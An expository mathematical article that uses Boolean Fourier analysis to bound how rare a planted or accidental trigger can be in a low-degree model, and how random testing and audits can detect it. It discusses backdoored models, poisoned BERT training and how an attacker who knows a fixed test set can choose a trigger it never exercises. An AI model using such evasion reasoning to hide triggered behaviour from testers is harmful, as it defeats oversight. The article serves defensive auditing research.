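# Low-Degree and Fourier-Concentrated Models as a Limit on Rare-Input Behavior

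## What is a rare trigger, and what does Fourier analysis say about a program?

A rare trigger is a condition on a program's input that holds with very small probability and switches the program to different behavior. The program can be a trained model or ordinary code. An attacker can plant the trigger, or it can arise by accident in training. For example, a spam filter might work correctly except that it lets through every message in which twenty particular bits match a certain pattern. If message bits were random, the pattern would appear with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about once in a million messages. The trigger probability, written α, is the fraction of inputs that satisfy the trigger under a stated distribution. A different distribution can give a very different α. An accomplice who knows the pattern can put it in every message he sends, and for his messages α is 1.

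Boolean Fourier analysis writes a function of bits as a weighted sum of products of those bits. If a behavior occurs on only a tiny fraction of uniformly random bit strings, as with a rare trigger, the sum must include products of many bits. This suggests that developers could make a model safer by ruling out such products, so that it cannot misbehave only on a tiny set of inputs. They would then be limiting the model itself instead of searching for bad inputs, but this works only under conditions that are easily broken.

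### Why random testing misses a rare trigger

Suppose a tester draws m inputs independently from the stated distribution. Each input misses the trigger with probability 1 − α, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) uses the same expression for the chance that random play-throughs of a simulated world never exercise a rare rule.

A tester who wants 99% confidence of at least one hit needs (1 − α)ᵐ = 0.01, so m = ln 100 / −ln(1 − α). For small α, this is about 4.6/α, because ln 100 is about 4.6 and −ln(1 − α) is almost exactly α. If α is one in a million, the tester needs about 4.6 million inputs. A million tests would miss the trigger 37% of the time, and a thousand would miss it 99.9% of the time. These figures assume that the tester recognizes the bad behavior on sight, which may not be true if the behavior is subtle.

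Real evaluations are at the small end of this range. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If a model received one billion queries a day from the same distribution as the tests, a one-in-a-million trigger would occur about a thousand times a day.

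Importance sampling can find rare events with fewer samples. It draws more often from the region where the event is likely and corrects for the bias afterwards, but it needs some idea of where that region is. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how hard that is to learn for language models. In their setup the prompt is fixed and the randomness comes from sampling the model's response, but the arithmetic is the same. They drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a small model, so that a behavior with probability 10⁻⁵ would still yield about 500 examples. They then compared methods for producing such examples with less computation. No method achieved this while staying faithful to the way the model really produces the behavior. The methods that train a new sampler failed mostly on the rarest behaviors, where they found few examples to learn from.

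Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each test query elicits the bad behavior, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to forecast the probability for the worst query in a much larger deployment. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This works when there are near misses to extrapolate from, but an all-or-nothing trigger may not produce any. The spam filter, for example, treats an input that matches nineteen of the twenty bits the same as one that matches none.

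A larger testing budget would not fully solve this problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, unrestricted models can carry triggers that no efficient test finds. This is why restricted classes of models are of interest. Averaging a model's outputs over noisy copies of each input can neutralize some triggers without finding them, but it does not establish whether the model contains one.

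### Bits as signs, programs as polynomials

Restricting a model by its Fourier expansion first requires treating the program as a function f that reads n bits and returns a number f(x). The number can be a score, or ±1 for a yes/no answer, and a program with many outputs is a bundle of such functions. The standard textbook, O'Donnell's *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2014), usually codes False as +1 and True as −1, which turns the exclusive-or of bits into ordinary multiplication. A bit b written as 0 or 1 then becomes (−1)ᵇ, as in Rothvoss's lecture notes of the same title (2025).

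For each set S of input positions, χ_S(x) is the product of the bits in those positions. It equals −1 when an odd number of those bits are True and +1 otherwise, so it computes their parity. For the empty set, the product is the constant 1. There are 2ⁿ such products, one for each set of positions.

These products behave like perpendicular axes. Average a nonempty product over all 2ⁿ strings and the result is zero, because the bits are independent and each is +1 as often as −1. Multiply two products together, and every bit they share cancels, since a ±1 number squared is 1; what remains is the product of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two sets. So the average of χ_S times χ_T is 0 when S and T differ and 1 when they are the same set. Functions on n bits form a space with 2ⁿ dimensions, one for each possible input, and 2ⁿ perpendicular axes are just enough to span it. Every function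 therefore has one and only one expansion

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x), with the sum running over all sets S.

This is the Fourier expansion, and the numbers f̂(S) are the Fourier coefficients. Each coefficient is the average of f times the matching product, f̂(S) = E[f(x) χ_S(x)], where E is the average over uniformly random strings. For a yes/no function, this equals the fraction of inputs on which f agrees with the parity of S minus the fraction on which it disagrees, so the coefficient is a correlation. A coefficient of 1 means that f is that parity, and 0 means that knowing the parity doesn't help in guessing f.

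The expansion depends only on a program's input–output table, so a neural network and hand-written code with the same table have the same coefficients. A program of realistic size has too many coefficients to list (twenty input bits already give over a million), so they are mainly used in proofs.

### The AND of two bits

The AND of two bits is True only when both bits are True, so in the ±1 coding it returns −1 on one of the four possible inputs.

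| x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| False (+1) | False (+1) | +1 | False (+1) |
| False (+1) | True (−1) | −1 | False (+1) |
| True (−1) | False (+1) | −1 | False (+1) |
| True (−1) | True (−1) | +1 | True (−1) |

To get each coefficient, multiply the last column by one of the products and average the four results:

- Constant term: (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 1/2
- x₁: (1 + 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 1/2
- x₂: (1 − 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1/2
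- x₁x₂: (1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −1/2

So AND(x₁, x₂) = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂. Substituting x₁ = x₂ = −1 gives ½ − ½ − ½ − ½ = −1, and the other three inputs give +1, as they should.

By Parseval's identity, the average of f(x)² equals the sum of the squares of all the coefficients f̂(S). To prove this, we square the expansion and take the average. The cross terms vanish because multiplying two different products gives a function whose average is zero, so only the squared coefficients remain. If f takes values ±1, the average of f² is 1, so the squared coefficients add up to 1. For AND, the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1.

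It is worth doing the same sum for a function that returns 1 when both bits are True and 0 otherwise, since that is how one would naturally write down a trigger. The function is a product with one factor for each bit:

((1 − x₁)/2) · ((1 − x₂)/2) = ¼ − ¼x₁ − ¼x₂ + ¼x₁x₂.

The squared coefficients now add up to 4 × (¼)² = ¼, the fraction of inputs that satisfy the condition. The same holds for every trigger written in 0/1 form, so the squared coefficients of the spam filter's trigger, which has twenty factors instead of two, add up to α.

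### Degree, weight and influence

The degree of a function is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term with a nonzero coefficient. AND on two bits has degree 2, but its lower-degree terms carry partial information, and seeing that one bit is False is enough to know the result. The parity of n bits is already a product, x₁x₂…xₙ, so its expansion has a single term, with coefficient 1 and degree n. No product of fewer bits is correlated with parity, so seeing all the bits but one gives no information about the result.

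Parity also shows that high degree does not make a behavior rare. It has the highest possible degree, yet it is True on half of all inputs, so a handful of random tests will show both of its behaviors. The argument about rare triggers relies on the converse, that a rare behavior has high degree.

A term with a nonzero coefficient counts toward a function's degree, however small the coefficient is. Fourier weight measures the size of the coefficients. It is the sum of their squares over a stated group of terms, such as all terms of degree 3. A function is ε-concentrated up to degree d if its weight on terms of degree above d is at most ε. The influence of a variable on a yes/no function is the probability that flipping that bit of a random input changes the answer. O'Donnell shows that it equals the total weight on terms that contain the variable. In AND, flipping the first bit changes the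 answer exactly when the second is True, which happens half the time, so the first bit has influence ½. The two terms that contain x₁ also have total weight ¼ + ¼ = ½. The table compares AND with two functions of three bits, including majority, which returns whichever value occurs more often and has the expansion ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

| Function | Weight at degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Influence of each bit |
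|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two bits | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | none | 1/2 |
| Majority of three bits | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Parity of three bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A function can have high degree even when most of its Fourier weight is at low degrees. The majority of n bits, for odd n, has degree n, but O'Donnell shows that for small ε and large n it is ε-concentrated up to degree 9/ε², a bound that does not depend on n. For majority on about a million bits, taking ε = 0.1 puts at least 90% of the weight at degree 900 or below, although the function's degree is about a million.

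A rare trigger is hard to find by flipping bits of random inputs and watching for a change, because each bit has little influence on whether the trigger holds. A flip can change whether the trigger holds only if it holds either before or after the flip, so no bit can have influence above 2α. Each of the twenty bits in the spam filter's pattern has influence of about one in 524,000, so a tester who flips bits on random inputs has nearly the same problem as before.

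A k-junta is a function that depends on at most k of its inputs. Its degree is at most k, because its terms contain only bits that the function depends on. A function that returns numbers can have low degree and still depend on many inputs. For example, the sum x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ has degree 1 and depends on every bit. Requiring a model to be a k-junta therefore limits how many inputs it uses in total, while bounding its degree limits how many it combines in a single term.

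### Other meanings of "frequency"

People often call high-degree terms "high-frequency", by analogy with sound. The word has two other meanings in the literature on backdoors (triggers that someone has planted), and results about those do not apply to high-degree terms.

*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, to images with and without a trigger patch and compares their spectra. Natural images have most of their energy at low spatial frequencies, so a patch can stand out at high frequencies. This transform analyzes one image at a time, whereas Boolean Fourier analysis applies to the function that maps all possible inputs to outputs. We therefore can't infer the degree of the function that reacts to a patch from how smoothly the patch blends into a photograph.

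The other use concerns smoothness in continuous quantities, and its findings seem to contradict the Boolean picture. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024) trained the language model BERT on a poisoned version of the sentiment-classification dataset SST-2 and measured how much of each learned mapping lay at low frequency. The mapping from triggered inputs to the attacker's chosen output was almost entirely low-frequency. Its high-frequency part was typically a hundred times smaller than that of the mapping on clean inputs, and the model learned the triggered mapping faster. *ProtegoFed* (2026) cites the same pattern, which researchers found by filtering the model's hidden states and output scores.

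The conflict is probably only in terminology. The triggered inputs in those experiments are analyzed as a group, and the model maps them all to one output, so the mapping within the group is close to constant. A constant also has degree 0 in the Boolean sense. The high-degree part of a rare trigger is the switch between inputs that satisfy the condition and near neighbors that do not. A training method that suppresses high frequencies in hidden states may therefore leave the switch intact, and could even favor the backdoor over the task.

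### Three proposed restrictions

The strictest of the three Boolean restrictions makes the model a polynomial of degree at most d, with d much smaller than n, so every coefficient on a set of more than d bits is exactly zero. A restriction to k-juntas lets the model combine its inputs in any way but gives it only k of them. Someone has to choose which k, and the model loses any information the other inputs would have provided.

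The proposal closest to current practice trains an ordinary neural network with an added loss penalty on Fourier weight above degree d. The penalty reduces that weight but doesn't force it to zero, so at best one can expect a network that is ε-concentrated up to degree d. By Parseval's identity, a trigger in 0/1 form has a total Fourier weight of only α, which is about one in a million for the spam filter.

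## How much high-degree structure does a rare behavior need?

The expansion of the two-bit AND extends to the spam filter's trigger, and to any other that holds when k chosen bits match a pattern. Write the pattern as a₁, …, a_k, where each aᵢ is +1 or −1. The factor (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 equals 1 when bit i matches and 0 when it doesn't, so the product

T(x) = ((1 + a₁x₁)/2) · ((1 + a₂x₂)/2) · … · ((1 + a_kx_k)/2)

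equals 1 when every bit matches and 0 otherwise. To multiply this out, pick either 1 or aᵢxᵢ from each factor. There are 2ᵏ ways to pick, each gives a different product of bits, and each comes with a factor of 2⁻ᵏ from the denominators. The trigger therefore has 2ᵏ nonzero Fourier coefficients, each equal to 2⁻ᵏ or −2⁻ᵏ. Changing the pattern changes only the signs. The squares add up to 2ᵏ × 4⁻ᵏ = 2⁻ᵏ, which is the trigger probability α, as Parseval's identity requires.

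There are C(k, j) terms of degree j, one for each way to choose j bits out of k. All the coefficients have the same size, so the share of the weight at degree j is C(k, j)/2ᵏ. This is also the probability of getting j heads in k fair coin tosses, so the weight clusters around degree k/2. For the twenty-bit trigger, α is 2⁻²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the weight is spread as follows.

| Degree | Number of terms | Share of the weight |
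|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 211 | 0.02% |
| 3 to 5 | 21,489 | 2.05% |
| 6 to 9 | 410,210 | 39.1% |
| 10 | 184,756 | 17.6% |
| 11 to 14 | 410,210 | 39.1% |
| 15 to 20 | 21,700 | 2.07% |

Only about 2% of the weight lies at degree 5 or below. The single degree-20 term holds about a millionth of the weight. Deleting it would lower the degree to 19 and change the output by 2⁻²⁰ on every input. But the function would then be slightly nonzero on every input outside the trigger, where it was exactly zero.

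Other triggers can be just as rare and have a much higher degree. O'Donnell shows that replacing each condition "bit i matches" with a condition on the parity of several bits doesn't change the number or size of the coefficients, provided that the k conditions are independent. Suppose a trigger checks the parity of twenty separate blocks of ten bits. Its probability is still 2⁻²⁰, but its terms now have degrees 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 200, with an average of 100. But a trigger this rare can't have a degree below 20.

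### The Schwartz lemma

Take a polynomial of degree d in n bits, in which no bit appears squared and which is not zero everywhere. The Schwartz lemma says that it is nonzero on at least a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of the 2ⁿ inputs. A trigger in 0/1 form is nonzero on exactly a fraction α of inputs, so α is at least 2⁻ᵈ, and

d ≥ log₂(1/α).

A trigger with a probability of one in a million needs degree at least 20, and one in a billion needs at least 30.

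Nisan and Szegedy (1994), in *On the Degree of Boolean Functions as Real Polynomials*, prove the lemma by induction on the number of bits. The claim holds for a single bit because the polynomial is either a nonzero constant, which is never zero, or a sloped line, which can be zero at +1 or −1 but not both.

For n bits, separate the terms that contain the last bit from those that don't:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = xₙ · g(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) + h(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

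On the half of the inputs where xₙ = +1, the polynomial equals h + g. On the other half it equals h − g. Both have one bit fewer than p, so the induction hypothesis applies to them whenever they are not zero everywhere. There are three cases:

- If h + g is zero everywhere, then h = −g and p = (xₙ − 1)g. This vanishes on the whole half where xₙ = +1. On the other half it equals −2g, and g has degree d − 1, because multiplying g by xₙ raises the degree by one. By the induction hypothesis, g is nonzero on at least 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ of that half, which is 2⁻ᵈ of all inputs.
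- If h − g is zero everywhere, the same argument works with the two halves exchanged.
- If neither is zero everywhere, each has degree at most d and is nonzero on at least 2⁻ᵈ of its half. Together they are nonzero on at least 2⁻ᵈ of all inputs.

The proof shows why rarity requires high degree. A polynomial that is zero on half of the inputs because of the value of one bit must have a factor such as xₙ − 1, which uses one degree. Each such factor halves the set of inputs where the polynomial can be nonzero, and a polynomial of degree d can have at most d of them. The AND of d bits, in 0/1 form, consists entirely of such factors. It has degree d and is nonzero on exactly 2⁻ᵈ of inputs, so no stronger lemma of this kind is possible.

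The lemma also applies to programs that return scores and to the difference between two programs, because it doesn't require the polynomial's values to be 0 and 1. This makes it the basis of a sampling test for models of exactly low degree. Nor does the lemma depend on coding the bits as ±1. Nisan and Szegedy point out that a function keeps its degree if True and False are coded as any other two numbers, though its number of terms can change greatly.

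However, the lemma gives no information about the size of the high-degree coefficients. For the twenty-bit trigger, the degree-20 term has a coefficient of about one in a million. The lemma alone does not rule out another rare trigger with almost all its weight at degrees 1 and 2 and a negligible amount at degree 20.

### The level-k inequality

The level-k inequality rules this out. Let W be the total weight of a 0/1-valued trigger on terms of degree at most k. Then, for every k from 1 up to 2 ln(1/α),

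W ≤ (2e · ln(1/α)/k)ᵏ · α².

The total weight is α and the right side has a factor of α², so for a fixed k, the share of the weight at low degrees is at most about α times a power of ln(1/α). This share goes to zero as α shrinks.

The proof in O'Donnell uses noise. Draw a random input x, then make a noisy copy y by keeping each bit with probability ρ and redrawing it at random otherwise. If x satisfies a rare trigger, y probably doesn't. For the twenty-bit pattern with ρ = ½, each bit of y agrees with the matching bit of x three quarters of the time, so y still satisfies the trigger with probability (¾)²⁰, about 0.3%. This probability can be higher for a trigger whose inputs are closer together, but the small-set expansion theorem limits it for every trigger. If x satisfies a trigger of probability α, then y satisfies it with probability at most α^((1−ρ)/(1+ρ)). For α = 2⁻²⁰ and ρ = ½, this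 bound is about 1%.

This theorem follows from hypercontractivity, a family of inequalities that limit a function's size after averaging over noise in terms of its size before averaging. O'Donnell proves the inequality for a single bit and extends it to n bits by induction.

Noise is useful here because it affects the Fourier terms in a simple way. Averaged over the noisy copies, a product of j bits shrinks by a factor of ρʲ, since a single redrawn bit makes its average zero. The probability that x and y both satisfy the trigger is therefore the sum of ρ^|S| · T̂(S)² over all sets S, where |S| is the number of bits in S. Terms of degree at most k shrink by no more than ρᵏ, so this sum is at least ρᵏW. By the small-set expansion theorem, the sum is also at most α^(2/(1+ρ)), which is no more than α^(2(1−ρ)). Putting the two together gives

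W ≤ ρ⁻ᵏ · α^(2(1−ρ)).

The right-hand side is smallest at ρ = k/(2 ln(1/α)), and substituting that value gives the level-k inequality. The inequality restricts k because ρ is a probability and can't exceed 1.

The table compares the inequality with the true values for the twenty-bit trigger, where ln(1/α) is about 13.9.

| Degree at most | Bound on the share of the weight | True share |
|---|---|---|
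| 1 | 0.007% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.59% |
| 5 | 74% | 2.1% |

At degree 2 the bound is nearly seven times the true value, and at degree 5 it is about 36 times too high. From degree 6 on it exceeds 100% and gives no information. In general, it stops being useful at a degree of roughly a quarter of log₂(1/α). But it applies to every trigger that holds on 2⁻²⁰ of inputs, including ones nobody has thought of, and it shows that each has at least 88% of its weight at degree 5 or above.

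Some of the gap between the AND's weight and the bound is unavoidable, because an equally rare trigger can have more low-degree weight than the AND. One example is a trigger that holds when an unusually large number of the input bits are True, with the cutoff set so that α is again 2⁻²⁰. When there are very many bits, the normal approximation puts its weight up to degree 2 at about 304α², compared with 211α² for the AND and a bound of about 1,420α². For degree 1 alone, O'Donnell gives a sharper bound of 2 ln(1/α) · α², which is about 27.7α² here. At that degree, this trigger has about 24.6α² and the AND has 20α².

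The inequality also limits how biased low-degree products can be on the triggered inputs. Because T is 0 outside the trigger, the coefficient T̂(S) equals α times the average of χ_S over the triggered inputs. Dividing W by α² therefore gives the sum of the squares of these averages. Over uniformly random strings, every average is zero except that of the constant product. For the twenty-bit AND, the 211 products of at most two of the chosen bits are all constant on triggered inputs, so they contribute 211 to the sum. The level-k inequality limits the sum to about 1,420 for any set of triggered inputs of this size.

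In *Detecting Low-Degree Truncation*, De, Li and colleagues (2024) use this sum, without its constant term, to test whether a collection of bit strings came from the whole space or only from an unknown subset of a certain kind. They use the level-k inequality to control the variance of their estimate. Someone with a collection of triggered inputs could look for the same bias in products of a few bits, but a tester who is still searching for the trigger has no such collection.

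The inequality also implies that planting a rare trigger in a yes/no model hardly changes the model's low-degree part, which limits what a comparison of two models could reveal. Suppose two yes/no functions, coded as ±1, disagree on a fraction δ of inputs. Their root-mean-square difference is 2√δ, and this alone shows only that their low-degree parts are at most that far apart. *Reduction From Non-Unique Games To Boolean Unique Games* (Eldan and Moshkovitz, 2021) gives a tighter estimate, as part of a proof about the difficulty of approximate optimization. It uses the corresponding inequalities for normally distributed inputs to show that the low-degree parts are only about δ apart. If δ is one in a million, this lowers the distance from about a thousandth to about a millionth. The same reasoning applies to bits, apart from logarithmic factors.

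This argument requires yes/no outputs. The level-k inequality as stated doesn't cover functions that return arbitrary numbers, which can be large on a few inputs and small elsewhere. The Schwartz lemma does cover them, so it is more general, although it gives no information about weight.

### The uncertainty principle

A rare trigger also needs many Fourier terms. By the uncertainty principle, a function that is nonzero on a fraction α of inputs has at least 1/α nonzero Fourier coefficients. A trigger that fires on one input in a million therefore has at least a million.

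For a 0/1 trigger, each coefficient is α times an average of ±1 values, so its square is at most α². The squares add up to α, so at least α/α² = 1/α coefficients must be nonzero.

The principle also holds for functions that return arbitrary numbers. O'Donnell leaves the proof as an exercise and credits the result to Matolcsi and Szücs in 1973. If the function is scaled so that its average absolute value is 1, every coefficient is at most 1 in absolute value, so the sum of the squared coefficients is at most the number of nonzero coefficients. If the function is nonzero on only a fraction p of inputs, its average absolute value on those inputs is 1/p, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its mean square over all inputs is at least 1/p. By Parseval's identity, this mean square equals the sum of the squared coefficients, so at least 1/p coefficients are nonzero.

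The k-bit trigger meets this limit exactly, with 2ᵏ coefficients and a probability of 2⁻ᵏ. So does the trigger that checks the parity of twenty blocks. The two have very different degrees, which suggests that the number of terms is a poor guide to degree. With 100 input bits there are about 4.1 million products of at most four bits, so a million terms would fit within degree 4. The Schwartz lemma is needed to show that a trigger with a million terms and a probability of one in a million has degree at least 20.

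The uncertainty principle is more useful than the Schwartz lemma for models that have few terms, whatever the degree of those terms. Suppose two models are each a weighted sum of at most 100 parities, some of them over hundreds of bits. Their difference has at most 200 terms, so unless the models are identical, they differ on at least one input in 200. The Schwartz lemma gives a far weaker bound for this pair because their degree may be in the hundreds. A developer could rule out very rare triggers by limiting the number of terms instead of the degree, though such a model might be even less useful in practice.

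A limit on the number of terms would have to use the ±1 coding, because if True is 1 and False is 0, the AND of twenty bits is the single product x₁x₂…x₂₀. A model with one term could then contain a trigger that fires on about one input in a million.

### A high degree but a tiny weight

These results measure different things, and the difference is crucial for a penalty on high-degree weight. About 98% of the twenty-bit trigger's weight lies above degree 5, but its total weight is only 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. Planting the trigger in a filter with ±1 outputs changes the output by 2 wherever the answer flips, so the difference between the altered and original filters has weight at most 4α, or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. The filter itself has total weight 1. Limiting the weight above degree 5 to 1% of a model's total would therefore allow a change more than 2,600 times as large, which is why approximate low degree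 protects much less than exact low degree.

Making the trigger rarer widens this gap. Each extra bit in the pattern raises the degree by one and halves the weight, so a forty-bit trigger has degree 40 and a total weight of about 10⁻¹².

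## Can a model of exactly low degree hide a rare trigger?

A yes/no model of degree d can contain a trigger, but if the intended behavior also has degree at most d, the trigger must fire on at least a 2⁻ᵈ fraction of uniformly random bit strings. For small d, random testing will find a trigger this common. This works only if the model's degree really is at most d and the tester knows the right answers.

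### The gap between two low-degree functions

Let f be the model and g the function it should compute, both with outputs ±1 and degree at most d. Subtracting g from f can't create a product of more than d bits, so f − g also has degree at most d. By the Schwartz lemma, f − g is either zero everywhere or nonzero on at least a 2⁻ᵈ fraction of inputs. Since f and g differ only on inputs that satisfy the trigger, a trigger that changes any answer has probability at least 2⁻ᵈ. A trigger that is the AND of d bits reaches this bound when g always returns False.

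The disagreements are also spread out, so changing at most d bits of any input can reach one. To see why, take a term of f − g with as many bits as any other, and fix all the bits outside it in any way. The term keeps its coefficient, because only a term with more bits could turn into it, and there are none. The remaining function of at most d bits is therefore not zero everywhere, so some setting of those bits makes f and g disagree. A tester who tried every input within d changes of a single starting point would be certain to find a difference if there was one. Random sampling needs far fewer inputs, though. With 1,000 bits and d = 2, the exhaustive search takes 500,501 inputs, while fewer than 20 random inputs find a difference with 99% probability.

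### A test with random inputs

If f and g differ, their disagreements are at worst as rare as a trigger with α = 2⁻ᵈ, so the earlier estimate of how many random tests are needed becomes

m = 2ᵈ · ln(1/δ).

If the model differs from the intended function on any input, a tester who compares the two on this many inputs will find a disagreement with probability at least 1 − δ. The table uses δ = 0.01 and a rate of 1,000 comparisons per second.

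| Degree d | Rarest possible disagreement | Random inputs needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 4,700 | 5 seconds |
| 20 | 1 in 1.05 million | about 4.8 million | 80 minutes |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | about 5 trillion | 160 years |

The number of input bits doesn't appear in the formula, so a model that reads a million bits needs no more test inputs than one that reads fifty. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% only triples the number of test inputs. But each additional degree doubles that number, and by degree 40 the test is impractical for most purposes.

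The same number of inputs is enough for a model with many yes/no outputs, because if the two models differ at all, at least one output differs on at least a 2⁻ᵈ fraction of inputs. It is also enough for models that return scores, as long as the tester compares the exact scores and no threshold later turns them into decisions.

The tester must draw the inputs after the model is fixed. Otherwise, an attacker who knows the test set can choose a trigger that none of the test inputs contain. With 1,000 input bits there are about 2.7 × 10²⁶ patterns on ten bits, and a fixed set of 4,700 random inputs misses about 1% of them, which leaves the attacker more than 10²⁴ triggers to choose from.

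### What the tester has to know

The test compares the model's answers with reference answers. If a company sends a model to a contractor for further training, the version it sent can supply the reference answers, and the test shows whether the contractor changed anything. Human experts might be able to supply reference answers for 4,700 cases, but not for 4.8 million.

The most serious practical objection to the test is probably that a learned model rarely matches its intended function exactly. Suppose a degree-10 model makes unintended errors on 2% of inputs. A run of 4,700 tests will produce about 94 disagreements from these errors, and a planted trigger with probability 1/1,024 will add about five more. The test correctly shows that the model differs from the reference, but someone still has to work out which of the about 99 disagreements are suspicious.

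The reference must also have low degree, since the gap depends on the larger of the two degrees. If the correct policy contains an exception with thirty conditions, a degree-10 model must make some errors, but they could be as rare as one in 2³⁰ inputs.

A tester with no reference may still be able to recognize bad behavior. In the simplest case, one answer is never acceptable, such as a controller's decision to open a valve that must stay shut. The intended function is then a constant, with degree 0, and the test works as before. In other cases, whether an answer is bad depends on the input. Suppose the answer True is bad whenever a rule r holds, where r is a 0/1 function of degree e. Bad behavior then occurs exactly where the product of (1 − f)/2 and r equals 1. This product has degree at most d + e, so bad behavior either never occurs or occurs on at least a 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁺ᵉ⁾ fraction of inputs.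 A rule of degree 5 would multiply the number of tests needed by 32.

### Juntas and decision trees

A k-junta is easier to audit than a general model of degree k. Once the tester knows which k inputs matter, he can fix the others arbitrarily and try all 2ᵏ settings of those k. For k = 10, this gives a table of 1,024 answers, which someone could read through for anything odd. The table covers every possible input string, including those that random sampling would almost never produce.

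If the model's code doesn't show which inputs are relevant, the tester can find them by estimating influences. A relevant input changes the answer for at least one setting of the other k − 1 relevant inputs. A random string has that setting with probability 2^(1−k), so every relevant input has influence at least 2^(1−k). Irrelevant inputs have influence 0. The tester draws random strings and, for each one, flips the n bits one at a time. Any bit whose flip changes the answer is relevant. With 2^(k−1) · ln(k/δ) random strings, the tester finds all the relevant inputs with probability at least 1 − δ. O'Donnell sets this as an exercise, with a running time polynomial in n and 2^k.

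Bit-flipping was almost useless against the spam filter's twenty-bit trigger, and it works here only because k is small.

A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, and the value of each bit determines which bit it reads next. Its depth is the largest number of bits it can read before it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. A tree of depth d has degree at most d. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf has a function that equals 1 when the input follows that path and 0 otherwise. Like the AND, this function is a product of at most d factors, one for each bit read. The tree's output is the sum of these products, each multiplied by the value at its leaf. A random input reaches any given leaf with probability at least 2⁻ᵈ, and exactly 2⁻ᵈ if the leaf is at depth d, so changing one leaf can affect as small a fraction of inputs as the general bound allows.

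A shallow tree is not necessarily a junta on few bits. Different branches can query different bits, so a tree of depth d can depend on as many as 2ᵈ − 1 bits, although it queries at most d of them on any one input.

Conversely, a yes/no function of low degree always has a fairly shallow decision tree. Nisan and Szegedy showed that a function of degree d has a tree of depth at most 16d⁸, and Rothvoss's lecture notes give a bound proportional to d⁴. The depth can exceed the degree. For example, the function that is True when exactly one or two of three bits are True has degree 2, but a tree needs three questions when all three bits are False. A developer who wants a low-degree yes/no model could therefore train a shallow tree without giving up much, at least for very small d.

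### How many inputs can a low-degree model use?

A yes/no function of degree d depends on at most d · 2^(d−1) inputs, however many it receives. Nisan and Szegedy proved this by comparing two bounds on influence.

If a function of degree d depends on bit i, that bit has influence at least 2^(1−d). Setting bit i to +1 and to −1 gives two functions. When the second is subtracted from the first, terms without xᵢ cancel and terms with xᵢ lose that factor, so the difference has degree at most d − 1. The difference is not zero everywhere, because the original function depends on bit i. By the Schwartz lemma, it is therefore nonzero on at least a 2^(1−d) fraction of inputs. These are the inputs where flipping bit i changes the answer, so their fraction is the bit's influence.

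The total influence is also limited. The influence of a bit equals the Fourier weight on terms that contain it. Adding this up over all the bits counts the weight of each term once for every bit in the term, which is at most d times. The total weight of a yes/no function is 1, so the influences add up to at most d. If each relevant input has influence at least 2^(1−d), there can be at most d/2^(1−d) = d · 2^(d−1) of them. (The original paper used the slightly weaker bound 2⁻ᵈ for each influence and got d · 2ᵈ.)

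Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks (2018), in *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables*, removed the factor of d. They replaced each input's influence with a weight of 2⁻ʲ, where j is the degree of the highest-degree term that contains the input. Every relevant input therefore has weight at least 2⁻ᵈ. They chose at most d³ inputs such that every term of degree d contains at least one of them. These inputs contribute at most d³ · 2⁻ᵈ to the total weight, and fixing them at random lowers the function's degree without lowering the average weight of the remaining inputs. Repeating the step for degrees d − 1, d − 2 and so on gives a convergent series, so the total weight stays below a constant. They reduced this constant to 6.614 by using the older bound for small degrees.

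*A tighter bound on the number of relevant variables* (Wellens, 2019) improved the constant to 4.416. The proof tracks the largest number of separate groups of bits that can each change the answer at a single input. This number also falls as bits are fixed, which limits how often the step that adds most to the bound can occur. *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures* (Wellens, 2020) lowered the constant to 4.394, and to 1.325 for monotone functions, where changing a bit from False to True never changes the answer from True to False.

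| Result | Number of relevant inputs | d = 10 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nisan and Szegedy | at most d · 2^(d−1) | 5,120 | 10.5 million |
| Chiarelli and colleagues | at most 6.614 · 2ᵈ | 6,772 | 6.94 million |
| Wellens, 2019 | at most 4.416 · 2ᵈ | 4,521 | 4.63 million |
| Wellens, 2020 | at most 4.394 · 2ᵈ | 4,499 | 4.61 million |
| Example by Chiarelli and colleagues | exactly 3 · 2^(d−1) − 2 | 1,534 | 1.57 million |

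The last row is a function they constructed, so the true maximum lies between that row and the best upper bound. The exponential growth is therefore real, not an artifact of the proofs.

These bounds are useful for auditing only at very low degree. A degree-3 model depends on at most 12 inputs, so there are at most 4,096 settings to check. At degree 4, the limit is 32 inputs, or about 4.3 billion settings. At degree 10, the limit is several thousand inputs, which have too many settings to check, so the sampling test is the better choice.

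Many real inputs have more than two possible values. Valyuzhenich (2026), in *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables*, extended the result to yes/no functions whose inputs each take q values, where q is at least 3. The bound is qᵈ times a constant that depends on q. The constant is 8.25 for q = 3 and about 0.43 for q = 10.

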